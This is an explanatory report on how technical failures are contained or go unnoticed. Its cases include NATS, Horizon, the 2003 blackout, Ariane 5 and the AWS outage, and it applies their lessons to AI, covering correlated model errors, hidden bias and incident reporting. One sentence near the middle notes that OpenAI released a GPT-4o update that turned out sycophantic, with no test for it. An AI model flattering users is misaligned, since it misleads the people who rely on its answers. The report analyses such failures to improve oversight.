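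The first limit took effect at 11:00 and allowed 360 flights an hour, about three-quarters of expected demand. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Staff also exempted 365 individual flights they judged they could handle safely. The program was working again at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last limits at 18:03.

The disruption lasted far longer, and some passengers completed their journeys only the following weekend. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that it affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights airlines cancelled and 95,000 who waited more than three hours. Yet the airspace had spare capacity by that evening. At 20:30, forecasts showed four arrivals an hour at Gatwick instead of the usual 20 or so, because airlines had already cancelled so many flights. Getting aircraft and crews back to the right cities takes days, even if the computer can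 catch up on flight plans quickly.

### Why NATS did not keep more people ready

Processing flight plans was mostly manual work until 2004. By 2023 the control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, had seven terminals for manual entry and enough trained staff to correct the few plans that the program normally rejected. The centre at Prestwick, in Scotland, had terminals too, but nobody had trained its staff to enter full plans.

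NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more people, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, to reach 80% of the program's capacity. They would cost £10.75 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a failure of this size every seven to nine years. Airlines and passengers bore most of the loss, so NATS had less reason than they did to pay for the staff.

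The panel nevertheless agreed with NATS that hiring on this scale was not justified, given the cost and the risk of errors. People typing hundreds of plans an hour would make more mistakes than the program, and controllers rely on those plans to keep aircraft apart. The panel asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving.

A quicker repair would have been cheaper. NATS engineers worked on the fault for four hours before contacting the manufacturer, which estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes. Processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after that contact. If NATS had called the manufacturer an hour into the failure and the repair had gone at the same pace, the program would have been running by about 11:20, twenty minutes after the first limit began, and the existing staff and store would have been nearly enough.

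### Closing switches by hand in Ukraine

Manual work went much better in Ukraine in December 2015. Intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC and SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations. Crews went to the substations, put the equipment into manual operation and closed the switches. Power returned everywhere within three to six hours, according to SANS.

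People can replace a computer far more easily when the things it sets stay as they are. Kyivoblenergo first reported about 80,000 customers without power, or roughly 2,700 per substation. A crew could restore power to thousands of homes in one visit by closing a switch, which stayed closed after they left. At NATS, each plan that somebody typed served a single flight and might need correcting an hour later.

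The crews also needed switches with manual controls and had to know how to use them. SANS praised the Ukrainian staff but warned that electricity companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. Two months after power returned, the Ukrainian companies were still running under what CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, called "constrained operations". The attackers had permanently disabled some of the devices that connected control rooms to substations.

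### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals plan for computer failures with "downtime procedures", which typically cover how to record treatment on paper, order tests by hand and find essential information about patients. Many hospitals used them on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Windows computers. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that some hospitals noticed little or no effect, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Some local emergency call centres were also down.

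*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured the disruption from outside, by checking at regular intervals whether hospitals' internet-connected systems responded. The study found disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals. More than half of these services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, but over a fifth involved patients directly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The count does not measure harm to patients or how well the paper procedures worked.

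Better measurements of care come from a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable computers and demand payment. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* examined two emergency departments whose computers worked normally while four neighbouring hospitals were under attack. Compared with the period before the attack, ambulance arrivals rose by 35.2%, the median time in the waiting room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but the pattern is consistent with patients going to the hospitals whose computers still worked.

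When a hospital's computers fail, it can rely partly on nearby hospitals. This helps less when the same faulty file has crashed their computers too.

Clinicians recalled the first two weeks of the ransomware attack as the worst, probably because hospitals had not yet improvised ways to work without the missing systems. Most of the CrowdStrike disruption was over in less than two weeks, but hospitals that have to use downtime procedures after a successful attack do so for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Paper forms that get a ward through one night may not be enough for several weeks.

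### Three ways AI can shrink the fallback

Suppose an insurer employs 100 people who each assess 20 claims a day. It gives the work to an AI model and keeps 30 of the people for difficult cases. After a few years, those 30 are out of practice, and each could assess only 15 ordinary claims a day. Meanwhile, filing a claim has become so easy that customers file three times as many.

| Change | Claims people could assess in a day | Claims arriving in a day | Share people could handle |
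|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Staff fall from 100 to 30 | 600 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Each person becomes slower | 450 | 2,000 | 22.5% |
| Claims triple | 450 | 6,000 | 7.5% |

The insurer ends up with the same manual share as NATS, 7.5%. Each of the three changes can look tolerable alone because their effects multiply. None of them causes trouble while the model works, and only the first requires somebody to make a decision.

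Organisations can also lose staff without cutting jobs. The NATS panel understood that by 2030 almost everyone with the expertise to maintain the existing flight-planning systems would have retired. An insurer that stopped hiring junior assessors would also run out of assessors, though more slowly than if it cut jobs.

The growth in volume may matter less than it appears to in the table, since not every claim is urgent. If only 400 of the 6,000 claims are from people who need money that week, 30 assessors could handle those and let the rest wait, but they would have to find the 400 first. NATS staff could tell that the urgent flight plans were those for aircraft about to reach UK airspace. If the insurer's model also sorts claims by urgency, staff working without it might have to read thousands of claims to find the urgent ones.

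A store of finished work would give the insurer some time, as it did at NATS. For example, the insurer could approve regular payments a week ahead and keep paying them while the model was down. A chatbot that answers questions as they arrive has no such store, so a backlog would start as soon as it went down.

### Do skills fade?

The most direct evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

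*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in colonoscopies done without AI assistance. The rate was 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later group.

The drop is unlikely to be chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods. The patients may have differed, or detection may already have been falling, and three months on either side is too short to rule out seasonal effects. The review found no other study that directly measured skill loss after exposure to AI, so the argument depends mostly on one comparison in one country.

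It is also unclear what the doctors lost, if anything. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the computer to highlight one. A hospital planning how to work without AI would need to retrain doctors who had lost the skill, but a habit like that might disappear within days of an outage.

A stronger design follows doctors forward instead of relying on past records. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studying doctors at different levels of experience and looking for learning as well as deskilling. A trainee who sees the computer mark growths she would have missed may begin to notice them herself, so AI could improve some doctors' ability to work without it while weakening that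 of others.

If skills do fade, people also become worse at noticing that the AI is wrong. When a model misses an adenoma, a doctor who can still see the growth without help is the most likely to catch the mistake.

### People who still do the work

AI often helps people who could do the job without it, and in those cases the manual fallback is much better than at NATS. If a colonoscopy clinic's AI fails, the clinic can stay open because it still has doctors and cameras, but its doctors would miss some growths that the AI would have helped them find. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% without it.

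Even with some loss of skill, such a clinic probably detects more with AI than without it. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points when it is available, as in Denmark, and lost skill lowers the rate by 6 points when it is not, as in Poland. If AI is down for one procedure in 100, the gain adds about 12 points to the average rate, and the loss subtracts less than a tenth of a point. The gain is far larger than the loss, though this is only a rough guide because the two studies involved different patients and detection rates were much higher in Denmark.

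The benefit for experts is less certain. The Danish experts found more adenomas with AI, but *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Karthikeyan, Delfino and colleagues, 2025), which studied only one doctor, calls AI "a tool, not a necessity" for experts.

This reassurance depends on people continuing to do the work. A doctor who uses AI still performs every colonoscopy, so she gets some practice each time. Nobody gets practice when an agent issues refunds alone, or when agents complete purchases without a person taking the final step, as they would in the payment systems Breeden described. A company can move gradually from the first arrangement to the second as its staff check fewer of the model's answers. Its headcount may not change as this happens, so headcount is a poor measure of whether staff could take over the work.

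### Finding out in advance

Practice would show how much people can still do by hand. The NATS panel recommended that airlines, airports and air traffic companies regularly rehearse major failures together. A report on a NATS failure in December 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning.

Realistic exercises can expose several of the kinds of problem that occurred in 2023. The telephone conference system could not handle all the airlines and airports that needed information. Staff had different ideas about how much time the four-hour store gave them, and some thought flights could continue normally until it had almost run out. An engineer typed the correct password but could not log in, because the first server to restart did not contain the password database. This contributed to a 26-minute delay in restoring the program.

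The insurer in the example could switch its model off for a day and count how many claims its 30 assessors processed and how many they got wrong. That would give it a measured manual rate for the formula, instead of one based on what the same people could do years earlier. It should choose an ordinary busy day, because a quiet one would make the fallback look better than it is.

Rehearsal is harder to justify when it affects patients. Suppose a clinic with the Danish detection rates did one colonoscopy in five without AI to keep its doctors in practice. Its average detection rate would fall from 59.1% to 56.6%, so it would miss adenomas in about 25 more of every 1,000 patients. Doctors could practise on recorded videos instead, at no risk to patients, though this would not test how well they handle the camera.

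## Does the record show that brakes work, or that some failures were lucky?

A rehearsal tests a brake directly, but most evidence about brakes comes from real disasters. Knight Capital stopped its router after 45 minutes, and CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes. Such cases are weak evidence that brakes generally keep software disasters small, because writers choose famous cases that have already ended, engineers built many of the brakes only after the disasters, and some failures may have ended well by chance.

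### A biased sample

Investigators usually publish their findings after a failure has ended, so a list of well-documented disasters leaves out those that nobody has noticed yet. Slow failures are the most likely to be missing. Suppose one fast failure and one slow one began every year from 2000 to 2026, and that each fast one was discovered within the year and each slow one after fifteen years. By the end of 2026, the list would contain all 27 fast failures but only the 12 slow ones that began by 2011. Slow failures would make up 31% of the list, although they were half of all failures.

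The gap is wider for AI. Chatbots based on large language models have been in mass use only since the end of 2022, so none of their documented failures could have taken more than about four years to come to light.

The list of famous cases also leaves out successes, because a limit that blocks a bad payment rarely leads to an inquiry. The programming error in the Therac-20 blew fuses for years, and people know about it only because the same error killed patients on the Therac-25. The list may therefore understate both how often brakes work and how often they fail to contain an error, and counting famous cases can't show which effect is larger.

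Comparisons within a single case are better evidence. Fame affects which cases people study, but it does not explain why one machine blew fuses and another killed patients, or why futures stopped falling before shares did in the Flash Crash. These comparisons give good reason to think some brakes work, but only against faults they can detect.

Single-stock halts, the Therac-25's beam circuit and the staged release of CrowdStrike's configuration files all came after the original disasters, so they cannot explain why those disasters stopped where they did. Evidence of whether these brakes work has to come from later failures. Single-stock halts have had several real tests, with mixed results.

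### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command centre near Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the commander on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm.

The warning came from a new satellite system called Oko. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer what they call a guess about the cause. High clouds above a missile base in Montana may have reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor, which was meant to detect the bright exhaust of a missile.

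Most of the account of Petrov's decision comes from interviews he gave years later, because the Soviet authorities kept the incident secret until the 1990s. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed the launch, according to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that rating under the conditions. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50". He was on duty only because a colleague was ill, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

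It is much less certain what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. In 2000 Forden and colleagues described the Soviet arrangements for authorising a launch as unclear. Pavel Podvig, one of those colleagues, was firmer in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), saying that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that warning. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, he said, so Petrov could neither order a launch nor prevent one. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to send a launch order. They would have sent that order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. False alarms were also fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them.

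If Podvig is right, several brakes remained after Petrov's, and the world depended on him much less than in the popular story. But Soviet forces did not always catch their mistakes. On 1 September, less than four weeks earlier, they had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Chatham House notes that the fighter pilot reported seeing flashing lights on the aircraft, but the controllers on the ground did not reconsider. The shooting does not refute Podvig, since a nuclear launch would presumably have required far more checks, but it shows that a chain of command can receive evidence of a mistake and still go ahead.

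A good outcome is weak evidence about the odds of disaster. If ten false nuclear warnings each had a 90% chance of ending harmlessly, there would be a 35% chance that all ten did. If one had led to nuclear war, few people might have been left to study software failures, so a list of false nuclear warnings is almost certain to contain only those that ended well.

The Soviet Union apparently added a better brake the following year. According to Forden and colleagues, it began using another satellite, over the eastern Atlantic, to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so reflected sunlight could not look like a launch to both satellites at once.

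### Horizon: a fault that looked like theft

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Software errors sometimes made it look as if money was missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office held its sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, responsible for these shortfalls. It prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

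The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. At least 50 to 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon scandal* gives the more familiar figure of over 900 wrongful prosecutions, 700 by the Post Office and 283 by other bodies. The Post Office brought its own Horizon-based prosecutions from 2000 to the autumn of 2013, and those in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years, which puts the average over fifteen years at slightly more than one conviction a week.

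Many more people lost money, their businesses or their health. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry's chair lacked the evidence for a definite finding on these deaths, but he considers a connection a real possibility.

Before installation began, some Fujitsu employees had found that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Sub-postmasters started complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The inquiry found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although some of its employees knew or should have known otherwise.

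False shortfalls raised no alarm because they looked the same as real thefts, and each appeared in a single branch. If the sub-postmaster covered the shortfall with her own money, the accounts balanced again and the visible sign of the error disappeared. Other sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting. The inquiry says their lawyers would probably have recommended this because a theft conviction usually meant going straight to prison. Each guilty plea could then be mistaken for evidence that the computer's figures were correct.

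People who blamed the computer had little success. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, refused to pay an unexplained shortfall of £35,000. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained everything you need to know*, the Post Office spent more than £300,000 defeating him in court, and the case bankrupted him. In another case, an expert found problems with Horizon. The Post Office paid the sub-postmistress and made her sign a non-disclosure agreement, so others in her position could not use the finding.

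The courts might have acted as a brake, and they did acquit some of the accused, but each acquittal helped only one person and left the same software running in every branch. Each sub-postmaster could see only her own accounts. The Post Office and Fujitsu were much better placed to look for a pattern across branches, but the Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. If it had accepted that Horizon was at fault, it would have had to question convictions it had won and repay the money.

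Sub-postmasters finally made progress by combining their cases. They formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 later sued the Post Office together. In 2019, twenty years after the first installations, a judge accepted their main arguments. Branches still use a version of Horizon, and the inquiry's chair has received evidence that it may be less reliable than he first assumed. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police investigating possible crimes had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest by May 2026 and aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

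### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Unlike Horizon's victims, who knew that something was wrong but could not stop it, the people who could have acted in the North American blackout of 2003 did not know that they needed to. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August, the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working and did not work again until after the blackout. To the operators, the absence of alarms looked much like normal conditions. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the failure, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC, the body that set the industry's reliability standards.

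Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m. three of FirstEnergy's main power lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. Each loss pushed more electricity onto the remaining lines. MISO, which coordinated the regional grid, should have been able to warn the company, but the program it used to assess the grid was out of action for most of the afternoon. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter from an earlier report by the official investigators, attributes this partly to an analyst who turned off the program's automatic mode to correct an error, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Two separate monitoring systems failed on the same afternoon for different reasons, so in this case bad luck weakened the brakes.

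FirstEnergy's operators had a brake in load-shedding, the authority to disconnect some customers to protect the rest of the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that by about 3:46 p.m. they would have had to cut at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, and that it may already have been too late. They cut nothing. The blackout then took out 61,800 megawatts, so the cut that might have prevented it was about 2 to 4% as large. About 50 million people were affected, and the task force puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

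Some electricity companies elsewhere had equipment that automatically cut off customers when the voltage fell too far, without needing an operator to notice an alarm. Northern Ohio had few automatic protections of this kind.

The automatic protection that did operate helped to spread the blackout. After FirstEnergy lost another major line at 4:06 p.m., power lines and generators across the region disconnected automatically to avoid damage, which shifted their load to nearby equipment. Trading firms' own limits had a similar side effect in the Flash Crash.

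The investigators made 46 recommendations. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that replacing voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones was at the top of the list. The investigators also criticised FirstEnergy for having no procedure for telling operators whether their monitoring tools were working. A simple precaution is to have the alarm system send a signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops.

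### Which AI errors would stay hidden?

Brakes usually stopped fast, visible failures, such as CrowdStrike's faulty file, but slow or hidden failures continued. The Therac-25 overdoses went unrecognised for months, and the Post Office denied the Horizon errors for years. This pattern is partly circular, because people tend to call a failure visible when somebody stopped it quickly. But the details of the cases support it. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, had the authority to act all afternoon and failed to do so only because they did not know they should.

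It also matters who sees a failure. Sub-postmasters saw Horizon's errors, and Knight's staff received emails about their router but did not read them. A signal is useful only if it reaches someone who recognises it and has the power and a reason to respond.

AI models can produce many errors that never reach such a person. Suppose a company's screening model accepts 20% of qualified job applicants from one group and 18% from another, equally good group. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test, the company would need about 6,000 applicants from each group. At 500 a year from each, collecting that many would take twelve years.

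If 1,000 such companies use the same model, about 10,000 people a year will miss out on a place because of its bias. But together the companies would see 6,000 applicants from each group in less than five days, so anyone who could combine their results would find the problem quickly. Horizon's errors were similarly hard to identify from one branch and much easier from many.

Errors that look like somebody else's fault are especially likely to persist. If a model gives a self-employed plumber slightly wrong tax advice, the tax office will probably treat the result as his mistake. A model that checks benefit claims for fraud could resemble Horizon even more closely, because people it wrongly flagged would have to persuade officials who already suspected them of lying.

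A model might introduce the same subtle weakness into thousands of programs. Each program could pass its tests and work normally for years, as Knight's router did. When the weakness causes a failure, an investigator may blame the programmer who accepted the code and never ask which model wrote it.

Testers can send an AI screening model the same application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name, and measure how its responses differ. They can't do this with a human decision-maker. Such a test could reveal a bias before it harms any real applicant. But somebody has to think of the right test first, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update.

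### How people find and record AI incidents

The best-known public records of AI failures rely mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database collects news reports and combines those about the same event into one entry. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Most of that difference must come from how the two projects find and define incidents.

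The OECD's monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. One entry, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, has an AI-written summary and classification and covers Sarah Breeden's warning about AI traders. The monitor can therefore include public warnings about future problems, but not unnoticed errors in working systems.

The 55% increase in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of how much more harm AI caused. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Time that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. He also attributes part of the increase to closer media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides news reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a smaller share of coverage over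 time. That could mean the harm has become rarer, or only that journalists consider it less newsworthy.

A database built from news reports would probably have missed the Horizon failure for years. The inquiry found that many convictions attracted publicity, but the reports made hundreds of sub-postmasters look dishonest and did not identify the software as faulty.

Companies have better evidence, including customer complaints and records of what their models did. But they may not want to create a list of their mistakes that somebody could use against them in court. The founder of the AI Incident Database wrote that the effort to collect safety data is probably at an impasse, and that progress depends on closer cooperation between companies' legal and engineering departments.

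The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California passed a similar requirement for frontier developers in 2025. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a discriminatory screening model. But a company can report only what it has recognised. A duty that starts when the company learns of an incident, like the 15-day deadline in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, also gives it a reason not to look hard for incidents. Aviation has a lower reporting threshold, and investigators learned of a malfunction on one JetBlue flight the same day, even though nobody had died.

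Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a broad definition of "incident" that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. That definition would cover near misses such as the blown fuses on the Therac-20. Their framework for designing a reporting system has seven parts, including the system's purpose and who takes part in it.

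Who may report matters most for hidden errors, because the people harmed are often the first to suspect them. An independent body could accept complaints from the public and look for similar ones about the same model. Many complaints would be mistaken, just as some of the shortfalls in post office branches were real rather than software errors. But the body could notice that hundreds of unconnected people were describing the same problem without first deciding who was right in each case.

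## What happens when one AI fault reaches many sectors at once?

Organisations with nothing else in common can use the same AI model, so hundreds of complaints about one model may come from a mix of hospital patients, bank customers and job applicants. Most of the mechanisms that contained earlier disasters depended on other organisations still working normally. When Knight Capital's router failed, investors could trade through other brokers. Airlines that grounded their Boeing 787s could put passengers on other aircraft, and during the ransomware attack patients could go to hospitals whose computers still worked. A fault shared by a whole sector removes these alternatives, and one shared by many sectors can also disrupt the electricity, telephones and payments that each sector needs to recover.

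Suppose a city has ten hospitals of equal size, and each can treat 15% more patients than usual. If one closes, the other nine can take all its patients by treating about 11% more each. If two close, the remaining eight have room for only 60% of the displaced patients. If five close, the remaining five have room for only 15% of the displaced patients.

### Two guidance units with the same software

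Engineers often fit a machine with a spare for an important part. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two guidance units, which measured its position and movement. They had identical hardware and software. The rocket steered by one while the other ran alongside, ready to take over.

On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket's active and backup inertial reference units both shut down about 37 seconds after the launch sequence began. The backup went first and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Each failed while converting a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and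 the rocket broke up.

The software came from Ariane 4, where the same number had always stayed within its limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The failed calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had protected four similar conversions against oversized values but left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, and the board later concluded that a ground test would have revealed the fault.

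The specification required each unit to shut down after any error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably still be working. But a design error affects both, and here the rule shut down what the board called "two still healthy" units. The board recommended that such equipment keep sending its best estimates instead of stopping. NATS's backup computer also shut down within seconds of the main one, but air traffic controllers had four hours of stored flight plans, whereas the rocket needed continuous guidance.

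### What a shared cause does to a backup

The *beta-factor model* estimates how much protection a backup loses when some failures have a common cause. Suppose each of *n* systems fails with probability *p*, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables all the systems together. Then:

chance that all fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Two systems can fail together because they share a fault or because each happens to fail for its own reason. Suppose each system fails 1% of the time, and let β be the fraction of those failures that are shared. If β is zero, the systems fail together 0.01% of the time. If β is 10%, shared failures contribute 0.1% and separate ones add about 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%. The two systems then fail together about eleven times as often as independent ones would, even though nine in ten of each system's failures are separate.

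| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two systems both fail | Three systems all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Adding a third system makes complete failure 100 times less likely if the systems fail independently, but it hardly helps when β is 10%. Making the existing systems more different from each other then helps much more. With two systems, reducing β from 10% to 1% makes complete failure about five times less likely.

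β depends on the type of fault. For Ariane's two units, it was probably low for a broken chip but was close to 100% for a software error triggered by the flight path. A fault in an AI model's parameters is similar to that software error because every copy of the model has it, although the copies may receive different prompts and their answers can vary randomly.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

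Using models from several companies should reduce β, but only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do, using more than 350 of them. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models score how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the scores with their own ratings.

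When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, two wrong models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

When two models make the same mistakes, one is less useful for checking the other. Suppose a company asks two models every question and sends a question to a person only when their answers differ. On questions like those in Helm, this check would miss 60% of the cases where both models were wrong, because they would give the same wrong answer.

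Models from the same company tended to make more of the same mistakes, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. The rate of matching errors was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

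These percentages describe what two models answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, so none of them is an estimate of β. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two well-informed people might make the same mistake. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest in the CV test included GPT-4o mini and a version of Claude from October 2024. Models have since become much more accurate and, if the pattern has continued, have a larger proportion of their remaining errors in common.

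### One algorithm, many employers

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) is an early theoretical treatment. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, theory predicts that employers who share an algorithm will collectively be less likely to hire the best applicants.

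When firms share a hiring algorithm, a good applicant can be more likely to be rejected by all of them, even if the algorithm is better than the recruiters it replaces. Suppose two firms each have a recruiter who overlooks the best applicant 30% of the time. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, both overlook her only 9% of the time. Then both firms switch to the same model, which overlooks her 20% of the time. Each firm is now more likely to notice her, but when the model overlooks her, both firms do, so her chance of getting no offer rises from 9% to 20%.

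Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all 20 firms use the same model, they interview the same applicants, and the other 75% get no interview. If the firms chose at random, only about 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20 in the test, about 20% of applicants got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still left far more than independent decisions would.

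Monoculture also benefited some applicants. When the simulation limited each firm to one hire, those who got jobs under a shared model tended to get ones they preferred, because applicants the model ranked highly received several offers and could choose between them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare can fall in one type of hiring market and finds no sign of a grave risk overall, but leaves other types to future research.

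A shared fault does less total harm in hiring than in most settings, because a job that one applicant fails to get usually goes to another. If a model recommends the same wrong dose at 100 hospitals, no other group of patients benefits. Results about total welfare in hiring are therefore weak evidence about cases like this.

### Amazon, October 2025

Organisations that use different AI models may still depend on computers and software rented from the same cloud company. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted most services in its most popular region, Northern Virginia, according to InfoQ (2025). It lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

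AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Amazon ran three copies of the program that updated this address, in separate locations, so that one failure would not matter. That night one copy was running very slowly and still applying an old update. A second copy applied a newer update and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new address with the old one, and the second copy deleted the old address, leaving the entry empty. None of the three copies could repair it.

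Amazon had three copies so that it could survive a failure, but two of them interfered with each other and caused one. A fourth copy would have created more opportunities for the same conflict.

Engineers restored the address by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage's length. Secondary failures took up the rest. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once, but the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they experimented, then slowed incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because new servers had not yet received their network settings. Engineers switched off the automatic removal to get that capacity back.

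The outage reached organisations with little else in common. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, and Amazon's own video and music streaming failed, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS customers could not open technical support requests for almost three hours.

The damage still had limits. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use those instead. But some functions in other regions relied on Northern Virginia, and a customer could easily have thought its backup region was independent until that night. For example, customers of one of Amazon's data-analysis services who signed in a certain way could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half.

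### Cloudflare, November 2025

Four weeks later, a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers websites to visitors and filters out attacks, disrupted thousands of websites and services, including the social network X, according to CyberInsider (2025). ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, found that a significant share of the services that depended on Cloudflare were returning errors within minutes.

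Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions put duplicate entries into a file that its software uses to recognise bots (automated visitors). The duplicates made the file longer than the software could accept, and the software that handles web traffic failed. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. CrowdStrike had a similar reason for sending its files to everyone at once.

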